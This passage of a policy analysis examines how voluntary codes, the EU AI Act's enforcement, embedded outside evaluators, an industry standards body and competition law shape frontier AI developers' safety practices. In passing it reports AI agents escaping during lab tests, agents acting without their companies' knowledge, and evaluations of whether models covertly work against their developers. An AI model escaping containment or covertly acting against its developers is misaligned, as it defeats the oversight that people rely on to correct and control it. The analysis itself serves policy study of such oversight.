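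Civil-society groups objected most to a change in the list of risks. An early draft would have made every developer of the most advanced models assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved this risk to an optional list, along with other threats to fundamental rights. The final version partly reversed the change by requiring companies to take such threats into account when they look for risks. But it names only four risks that companies must always treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

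When the code came out, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, urged developers to sign it. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs," she said, according to IAPP. Stakeholders can include children's charities and human-rights groups, but she was addressing the companies.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews (2025)). Civil-society groups thought lobbying had made the code too weak, which could be true of some clauses even if Meta was right about others.

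### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025. In September 2026, the list on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was shorter. It included 21 companies that accepted all three chapters (transparency, copyright, and safety and security), among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. The Commission doesn't explain there why some companies are no longer listed.

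xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It never joined Thorn's pledge, so this code covers a developer that a purely voluntary one missed. Meta has signed nothing. No Chinese developer was among the early signatories, according to TechInformed, and none of the best-known ones appears on the September list.

A signatory can show that it complies with the AI Act by showing that it follows the code. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than it offers companies that prove compliance in other ways. Signatories also sit on a task force, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so signing may reduce the size of a fine as well as the risk of one.

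Civil-society groups get much less from the arrangement. The safety chapter requires each developer to write a framework for managing severe risks and to report on its models, but these documents go to the AI Office. Companies have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral AI, which had published no full framework under the Seoul commitments, could therefore meet its European duty without publishing one.

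### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Developers' duties under the AI Act began on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models, require companies to reduce risks and fine them up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). In extreme cases it can take a model off the market.

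For a large developer, the percentage matters far more than the 15 million. Suppose a company has a turnover of 20 billion euros and would save 50 million by skipping a required safety test. The maximum fine is 600 million, so a 10 per cent chance of receiving it would make the test the cheaper choice. The maximum for a single violation of California's SB 53 is far smaller. But the Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, and companies may expect a first fine to be well below the maximum.

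The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers and dealt with the Office directly, so the requests probably went out on the earlier date. Virkkunen didn't write about them publicly until the end of that week.

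Some of the requests concerned safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. More than 30 companies received letters in all, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), but the Commission did not name them.

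The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three break-ins soon became the main subject. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

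Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, it had asked many questions but had not announced a formal case, a corrective order or a penalty.

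A formal case would have to settle whether the Act covers what happened. The agents escaped during tests, and the Act exempts some research before a product goes on sale. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October. The companies could argue that a model in a laboratory is still research. The Commission could answer that developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce risks during development, and that an escape suggests they did this badly. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the safety chapter, so investigators could at least compare their conduct with an agreed list of steps.

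The Commission also has a small staff for the job. It announced an enforcement team of 38 in July (McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Pour Demain, a non-profit that works on AI policy, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA published an open letter in November asking EU leaders to enforce both the Act and the code in full, with fines and removal from the market where necessary. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to check what companies report, such as how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests. Uuk (2026) summarises the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which is published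 by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for similar measures.

Groups also have some official channels. The AI Office has opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers. In November the Advisory Forum, which advises on how to apply the Act, elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of its two chairs, to represent non-commercial views. She can advise the Commission but cannot make it act, just as the groups that complained about OpenAI to California's attorney general cannot make that office act.

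### How much to credit to the codes

The best evidence that the hate-speech code had an effect of its own is the rise in the share of reported posts removed, from 28.2 to 59.1 per cent. European countries already had laws against incitement to hatred in 2016, yet platforms left most reported posts online. The code added a deadline and a public score, and Jourová's threat of legislation and the German bill gave companies a reason to care about that score. Companies might have tolerated a bad score without the threat, but Jourová needed the tests to have a figure showing that they were failing. The improvement probably depended on both the threat and the tests, and the unofficial tests suggest that it was smaller outside the official testing periods.

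The DSA has not produced a visible second jump in the removal rate. The 2025 rate was slightly below the 2022 rate. The two are not comparable because the method changed, but a large improvement would probably have been visible anyway. So far, the law has mainly added a duty to undergo audits and the possibility of a fine.

For AI models, the law accounts for most compliance since 2025. Meta, which refused to sign the code, has the same legal duties as signatories such as OpenAI and risks the same maximum fine. Refusing to sign spares a company the code's procedures, but it must still obey the Act. The code accounts only for precautions that go beyond the Act and any that companies took sooner because they had signed. Meta's complaint that the code exceeds the Act implies that there are some precautions of the first kind, at least if signatories carry them out.

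The year before August 2026 would have been the best time to measure the code's effect, because developers had legal duties but faced no fines. If signatories had complied much better than Meta and the other non-signatories, signing might have been part of the reason. No published test compares the two groups the way the hate-speech rounds compared platforms. The letters of August 2026 are only weak evidence. More than 30 companies received them and only 22 had signed any part of the code, so at least nine recipients had signed nothing. The Commission knows how many of the companies without a training-data summary were signatories, and publishing that number would help compare the two groups.

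## Which conditions carry over to AI developers

The contracts in Bangladesh and Montana changed companies' behavior, and the hate-speech code did too, at least during testing. Six conditions help explain why, and frontier developers meet only some of them.

| Condition | Where it held | Whether it holds for AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leverage: somebody can make a breach expensive | Brands could drop an unsafe factory; the Montana groups could challenge permits | Partly. Staff and investors have power but have seldom used it to enforce safety promises |
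| Inspection: outsiders can see whether the company complies | Engineers entered the factories; ranchers could sample the streams | Partly. Anthropic has admitted evaluators on fairly broad terms, OpenAI on narrower ones |
| Representation: the group answers to the people it speaks for | Garment workers' unions have members | Seldom. Most groups answer to their boards and donors |
| Coverage: most competitors accept the same rules | 220 brands had joined the Accord by 2015 | Not by agreement alone. Competition law also limits joint promises |
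| Legal backstop: a law applies if the code fails | Platforms faced a German bill, then the Digital Services Act | Yes in the EU, partly in California, hardly at all in federal law |
| Pace: the text stays relevant | Fire doors and river water change slowly | Only if the code has a strong review clause |

### Leverage: who could drop a developer

A Bangladeshi factory that lost ten brands at once might have had to close. A frontier developer sells to millions of people and businesses, so few customers have that much power over it. A civil-society group therefore needs allies whose departure would hurt the developer.

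Large customers could write a code into their purchasing contracts. A school authority, for example, could reserve the right to switch to another chatbot if the developer skipped a promised child-safety test. But customers use their power for their own purposes, as when Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it kept a promise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent developers the computers they need, could hurt a developer more than most customers could. But all three own stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic, so they would lose money by using that power.

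Insurers often inspect what they insure, and they can charge more for a factory without sprinklers. But in November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Insurers have little reason to inspect risks they won't cover.

Investors can influence a developer's decisions. SoftBank's right to cut its investment gave OpenAI a reason to hurry its restructuring, though the change SoftBank wanted had nothing to do with safety. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Shareholders in a listed company can sue if it misleads them about its risks and they lose money, which makes false safety claims more expensive. But they may also prefer a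 company that drops a promise openly to one that keeps it and launches six months late.

Employees probably have the most leverage, because developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within days. The episode shows how much power staff have, but not that they would use it for a safety code. A letter on slowing AI development is more relevant, although signing it did not require a threat to resign. thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* counts 1,224 signatories from frontier developers and says that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

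Employees can also tell an outside monitor what to look for, if they are not too afraid to do so. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A negotiated code could reduce that fear by giving every employee an explicit right to talk to the monitor in private.

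### Inspection: evaluators inside the company

A frontier model is harder to inspect than a fire door because it runs on the developer's computers and the developer may change it between tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. They point out that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means.

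A developer may also control what evaluators publish. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. METR (2025) reported that its non-disclosure agreement required it to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval.

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company, an arrangement much closer to factory inspection (Amodei, 2026). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help to assess models during and after training. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

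The pledge left open who would control publication. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over it because they feared leaking trade secrets. The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were more favorable to METR. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

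The independent evaluators embedded at Anthropic still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of that design because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work.

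OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the table compares them with Anthropic's. One of the assessments examines reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Narrow redactions; some material off limits |
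| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Four months; needs confirmation to publish what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
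| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, to find and fix faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's rule on what employees tell it shows how a limit on publication can matter. If an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that her team had skipped a test, Apollo could publish this only after OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If neither happened, the engineer's statement would stay out of the report, but Apollo could still say that OpenAI had refused to confirm information and explain how this limited its conclusions.

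OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge, as the critics say. The evaluators have no access to Slack, where employees discuss their work, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before it talks substantively with anyone not on an approved list. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that interviews with staff help evaluators "find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list.

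As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a negotiated code, that gap matters more than Slack. A civil-society group could not learn from Goodfire's work on training runs, for example, whether OpenAI had run a promised child-safety test.

Outside evaluators can reach unwelcome conclusions. In May 2026, before the embedding began, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey with a small sample.

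More access also brings more material than a small team can read. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and a colleague from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. (Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

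The tests are also limited. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results may reveal little outside the test's specific settings. An inspector can therefore be more confident that a developer ran a test than that the model is safe. Codes will work better if developers promise steps that an inspector can verify.

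### Who chooses and pays the inspector

In Bangladesh, a committee that included union members appointed the inspector, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and could stop inviting one that embarrasses them. METR reduces its dependence on AI companies by refusing payment for risk assessments, though it accepts free access to their models.

Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, not a non-profit. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture might still do careful work, but an unfavorable report would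 put its other business with Anthropic at risk, as well as the evaluation contract.

Two California bills deal with this market. AB 1405 decides which audit rules apply under Adam's Law. Its 2025 version would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, let people report misconduct to that agency, and set rules on conflicts of interest. Such a register could help a charity avoid an auditor with a bad record, but it would not stop a developer from picking the most lenient auditor on the list.

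Under SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damage. The defence would give developers a strong reason to submit to inspection, but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier. An injured person might lose a good claim because the certifier had been careless.

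To keep developers from shopping for evaluators, Anthropic has proposed federal rules that include a system to rate evaluators and assign them to developers, The Decoder reports. A civil-society group could ask for something similar without waiting for a law. For example, the developer could pay into a fund each year, and the group could choose the evaluator from a list both sides had approved. The Montana mining company already pays for experts whom its neighbours choose.

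### Representation: whom a group speaks for

Union members can vote out leaders who make a bad deal, but the children a child-safety charity speaks for have no such vote, and their parents have one only if the charity gives it to them. This weakness showed in California, where Common Sense Media negotiated alone and other advocates objected to its concessions.

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, offer the best-known scheme for including such groups. They start from the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to supervise. A public-interest group can guard against this if the law makes it a third party in regulation, with three rights:

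- It sees all the information that the regulator sees.
- It has a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
- It has the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute the company.

The coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring had none of these three rights under the memorandum. With them, it could have read the safety committee's contract, argued over the 21-day notice clause and gone to court itself.

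Companies can capture the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore argue that the position should be contestable, so that other groups can compete to replace a guardian that has become too friendly with the company. If Common Sense Media monitored a developer under a three-year term, for instance, John Bennett's allies could apply for the role when the term ended and point to any breaches Common Sense Media had missed.

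Contestability gives a developer less reason to sign a voluntary code, because the developer can't tell who will be monitoring it in three years. The problem is worse if rival groups compete by promising to be tougher. But if the developer has a say in choosing the next monitor, the contest may favour the most lenient candidate, so somebody else has to choose, perhaps a panel of parents' organisations. The code should also fix the monitor's powers so that a new group cannot demand different terms.

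Developer funding makes the problem worse. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments on proposed American federal regulations from 2003 to 2015 with grants from companies' charitable foundations. Shortly after receiving a grant, a non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rules as its donor, and its comments resembled the donor's more closely than other non-profits' comments did. The grants may not have changed anyone's mind, since companies may give to groups that already agree with them. Either way, a regulator would be wrong to count such a group as an independent voice.

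There appears to be no comparable study of AI developers' grants, and a few cases can't establish a pattern. Common Sense Media's institute has taken money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation and has still published critical assessments of chatbots. Grants are more likely to influence what a group chooses not to do. A charity that depends on a grant may decide against a lawsuit or a ballot measure, and outsiders may never know it considered one.

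A group that refuses company money can still face questions about its independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, objects that METR receives some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. That tie is much weaker than a grant from Anthropic, and METR's criticism of the company's risk report counts against the suspicion. But people who work on AI safety often know one another, so even a financially independent group may hesitate to embarrass a friend.

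A civil-society group could limit the influence of funding by publishing every grant and refusing money from any developer it is negotiating with. If it needs the developer's money to pay for monitoring, the contract should fix the amount for the whole term, because a yearly grant gives the developer a chance to punish criticism at each renewal.

### Coverage: the proposed standards body

A developer that is alone in accepting costly tests may lose sales to a competitor that refuses them. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a common standards body, an idea Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed in July. He expected the industry to provide most of the body's funding, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

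Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It would operate without government oversight, according to a report by The Information cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Stocktwits' *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* adds that it would define how voluntary safety commitments should work in practice. This could help civil-society groups by giving vague promises a common meaning.

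The AI companies' proposed body is modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. American law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA. FINRA can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. But the AI companies have not explained what powers their body would have, and xAI or DeepSeek could presumably ignore it.

They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The White House had also told them to reach consensus in the industry before the government became involved. Under that condition, a company that dislikes the standards can prevent consensus by staying out, which delays the government backing that would force it to take part.

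The other objection is that the body could be too effective against smaller competitors. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should draft the rules, who may take part and whom they will benefit, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. For example, a testing programme that costs 20 million dollars a year (an invented figure) would be trivial for Google but a serious burden for a start-up.

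Mistral AI's complaint about the Future of Life Institute's index also applies here. If the common standard requires safeguards that users can't remove, a developer that publishes its model weights will fail, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it. Such a rule might be justified for the most dangerous models. But companies that sell access to closed models would benefit from it commercially, which is a good reason not to let them write it alone.

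Putting representatives of consumers, workers and smaller developers on the board would address part of Gomez's objection. The people reportedly under consideration for senior roles include former officials, a venture capitalist and AI safety researchers, but nobody from a consumer or children's group.

### What competition law allows

Competition law restricts what rival companies may promise one another, even when their aims are good. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A shared method for testing models would probably be acceptable if it were open to all. An agreement to postpone new models for six months is legally much riskier, because it resembles an agreement to limit supply.

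American courts have been sceptical of safety as an excuse for limiting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable.

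In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. All three carmakers had the technology to do so. A common AI safety standard could also limit competition on safety if developers treated its minimum as a maximum.

Anthropic's chief executive concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Journal du Net's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google DeepMind travaillent à la création d'un organe* (2026) also reports that the planned body might need a law to avoid competition problems.

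A civil-society group can avoid some of this risk by signing a separate code with each developer, because the group doesn't compete with any of them. The contracts should not depend on one another. If OpenAI promises to delay a model only if Google does, and the group carries messages between them, a court might treat the two contracts as one agreement between competitors. Citigroup's chief executive could offer to call other banks about their environmental policies, but a call between two developers about release dates would raise legal concerns.

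### Legal backstop: three studies of self-regulation

Three American studies suggest what happens to voluntary programmes with and without a regulator watching. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's safety programme. The trade association had made the programme a condition of membership in 1989, but at the time it did not require outside inspections or expel members for failing to comply.

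King and Lenox used official records of toxic emissions from more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same sector. Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more for their size and sector were more likely to belong, which suggests some used membership to protect a poor reputation.

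Since dirtier companies chose to join, they might have done badly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that plants in the programme emitted 15.9 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than equivalent plants outside it. Both studies rely on the plants' own figures. The association later began to require outside certification, so the results count against self-regulation without inspectors or penalties, as in the Partnership on AI's framework and the Dumfries House Principles.

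In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) tracked American industrial sites from 1993 to 2003 that were already regulated under the Clean Air Act. Some had committed to police themselves under a federal programme that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. They asked which of these sites then improved their compliance.

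Sites were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

The result about threats is awkward for civil-society groups, since a threat is often the only reason a developer negotiates with them. Threats may still be worthwhile, because a developer that nobody threatens may promise nothing, whereas the sites in the study had to obey the Clean Air Act whether or not they joined. But the result suggests that an agreement signed under pressure needs closer monitoring afterwards.

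By this standard, Europe has the strongest backstop on paper, with large fines and a duty that also covers developers that don't sign. But it plans an enforcement team of 38 people and has not yet shown the close surveillance that mattered in Short and Toffel's study. California's SB 53 relies mainly on documents and reports from the companies. These laws influence what developers write, but only inspection can show whether their teams follow it. OpenAI, for example, says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it designed the document to meet the baseline requirements of both California and the EU.

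California may be moving in that direction. Hashim and colleagues report that in November 2026 the state announced proposals for independent monitors in AI laboratories and for emergency shutdowns. A state monitor could check a company's conduct against its promises, which the evaluators at OpenAI do not do, and the company could not decline to renew the monitor's contract.

### Pace: how a fixed text can govern a changing product

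The Accord's 2013 rules on fire doors still make sense, but AI capabilities change quickly. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A voluntary code that names a particular model may be out of date within months, and one that refers only to a chatbot's "replies" may not cover an AI agent that can spend a child's money.

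Even the inspection can take too long. If a developer releases a new model every four months, a four-month assessment will describe a model that is about to be replaced. The findings may still apply to the next model if the two share their training methods, but someone has to check whether they do apply.

When circumstances change, developers usually rewrite their own promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its fourth level of safeguards, by the time any model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released its first third-level model, Claude Opus 4, without fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The new policy described the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4 but lacked the detailed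 warning tests originally promised.

Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for deciding that the promise was outdated, since two years is a long time in AI and the first version was partly guesswork. But because the company made that decision alone, outsiders could not easily tell whether the promise had become irrelevant or only inconvenient.

A review clause in a negotiated code should separate the code's purpose, which stays fixed, from the tests, which can change. For example, the developer could promise for five years that its products will not help children hurt themselves, while an annex lists the current tests and the products they apply to. The two sides would revise the annex but not the promise.

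The review clause should not rely on fixed dates alone. If reviews are yearly and the developer releases a new model every four months, three models could appear between reviews. The clause should also require a review before the developer launches a new kind of product, or after an incident shows that the tests missed something. A developer might object that the charity's schedule could delay its releases. The parties could address this by setting a short deadline for the review, say 30 days, after which the developer may launch under the existing tests.

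The most important part of the clause is what happens if the parties can't agree. If the old annex lapses, the developer can escape the code by refusing every proposal. If it stays in force indefinitely, the developer may have to run useless tests, and the group can refuse to update them unless it gets something in return. The Montana contract sends such deadlocks to arbitrators, but they can take most of a year to decide, by which time a developer could have replaced the product. An AI code could name a technical expert in advance and give her two weeks to choose between the two sides' final proposals. Because she could not impose a compromise, each side would have a reason to propose something sensible.
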